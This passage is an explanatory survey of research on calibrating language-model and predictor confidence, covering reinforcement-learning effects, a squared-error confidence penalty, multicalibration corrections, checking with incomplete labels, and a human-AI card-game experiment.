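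The usefulness of a model's confidence can also depend on when the checker measures it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured its top choices for the next token, and tested only whether confidence was higher for successes than for failures, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. Before any reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning ranked a problem it would solve above one it wouldn't only 32% of the time, worse than chance. With confidence measured after the reasoning, a majority vote among the most confident 10% of that version's solutions was right 62.8% of the time, against 57.4% for a vote among all of them. For the version fine-tuned on another model's solutions, the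 same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

### Training with a squared-error penalty

In theory, rewarding a model for correct answers and subtracting the squared error of its stated confidence should favour honest confidence without reducing accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* on a 7-billion-parameter base model. They used 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions could not be answered with certainty. The last column averages over six other datasets.

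| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to state confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The second row is what one would expect if training ignored the stated confidence. The model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

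The penalty removed most of this error on the task used for training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets the ECE was still 0.21, so the model's stated confidence was unreliable there. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Training the model first on 500 written analyses of uncertainty improved its calibration on mathematics further, but sharply reduced its accuracy on other subjects. These tests sort answers into ten ranges of confidence and do not divide a dataset into groups, so they would miss errors that cancel within a range.

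*RL-ARC* (2026) reports that earlier calibration training still left models too confident in wrong answers on unfamiliar benchmarks, and that optimising for calibration often reduces accuracy. It proposes using the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that if a model starts out stating the same few confidence levels almost every time, reinforcement learning has little chance to reinforce others that would earn a higher reward. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wide range of well-calibrated confidence levels improved calibration in tests on 16 benchmarks.

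### When a separate correction helps

For predictions from tables of data, ordinary calibration is sometimes enough. Hansen and co-authors studied in 2024 when it is worth adding a multicalibration step to a trained model. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), they found that for some tasks and groups, ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction. One such method is isotonic regression, which replaces the predictions with the best-fitting values that keep their order. It does not use information about groups, so it can help only with errors that the groups share. But a separate correction needs labelled cases that then cannot be used for training.

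*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* traces part of the practical difficulty to the usual algorithms' habit of rounding all predictions again at every step.

Meta's method for models in production, *MCGrad* (2025), has had mixed results on public data. On a bank-marketing dataset, it lowered all five reported error measures by at least 40% relative to the uncorrected model. On another dataset, isotonic regression came within about 7% of a single-round version of MCGrad on every measure. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how much of the error is specific to particular groups, which a developer can check before adding the correction.

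### Checking without reliable labels

Checkers often have incomplete labels. For example, a hospital may have a list of patients with a confirmed disease but no patients it knows to be healthy. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that it can still estimate the bias of any test. Let w(x) be the test's weight and π the share of all patients who have the disease. Then

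E[w(x)(y − p(x))] = π · E[w(x) | y = 1] − E[w(x) p(x)]

The hospital can calculate the first term on the right using only confirmed patients and π, and the second using only unlabelled patients and their predictions. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease and half of the confirmed patients smoke. Smokers with the disease then make up 10% of all patients. If 40% of all patients smoke and their average prediction is 35%, the predictions imply a figure of 14%. The bias is 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04, and calculating it requires no confirmed healthy patients.

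The estimate depends on π being accurate. If 15% of patients have the disease instead of the assumed 20%, the bias is −0.065. The confirmed patients must also be typical of everyone with the disease, and they won't be if doctors mostly test severe cases.

The same approach works with two unlabelled populations that contain known, different shares of ill patients. An overseer could apply it to two collections of claims knowing only what share of each is true, as long as the true claims look alike in both collections and so do the false ones. The approach could also correct for human verdicts that are wrong at known rates. It could correct for judges who are misled by particular kinds of claims only if the overseer knew how often this happened for each kind.

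Futami and Ishida tried three types of incomplete label on four datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical care, with six kinds of predictor. For the two types described here, the estimates were mostly close to those from full labels. Estimates from the third type, in which each positive example comes with a probability, were less reliable because another model had estimated those probabilities.

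The experiments also used the incomplete labels to correct the predictors. This often reduced multicalibration error, especially for predictors trained on incomplete labels, which started out worse. Even with full labels, the correction did not always help, partly because many ordinary predictors already had little error. On images of faces and online comments, simply rescaling the predictions often worked as well as the multicalibration algorithm. These experiments used a fixed list of subgroups and ranges of predictions. A much longer list would be feasible, because the number of labels needed grows as slowly with the number of tests as it does for full labels.

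### A person with information of their own

A person who uses a prediction often has evidence that the AI lacks, and multicalibration tests can include that person's confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 participants in an online card game. Of these, 302 supplied data for the correction, and the rest played in four groups of about 100.

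In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and stated how likely red was. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answer. The AI gave each probability for two piles, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount, so it was perfectly calibrated by design.

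The experimenters controlled which cards people saw. One group saw too many black cards from the redder pile and too many red cards from the blacker one, so for a given AI probability, these participants tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw one biased in the opposite direction. Among participants whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the second and third groups ended up choosing that colour more often than those in the misled group, by at least 15 percentage points.

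The fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the first, but with a multicalibrated AI. Multicalibration sorted the rounds into 20 cells, using four levels of the participant's confidence and five ranges of the AI's probability. In each cell, it replaced the AI's probability with the average share of red cards. This lowered the average misalignment between human and AI confidence by about two thirds, and the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12.

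Participants' decisions improved much less. Their final choice was the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often than in the first group. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The AI's overall ECE hardly changed, falling from 0.036 to 0.033, so a check that ignored the participants' confidence would not have detected the problem.

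Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect the effect to be larger with more data or narrower ranges of the AI's probability. Their correction also had the advantage of using the true share of red cards in each pile, which few overseers would know, instead of single yes-or-no outcomes.
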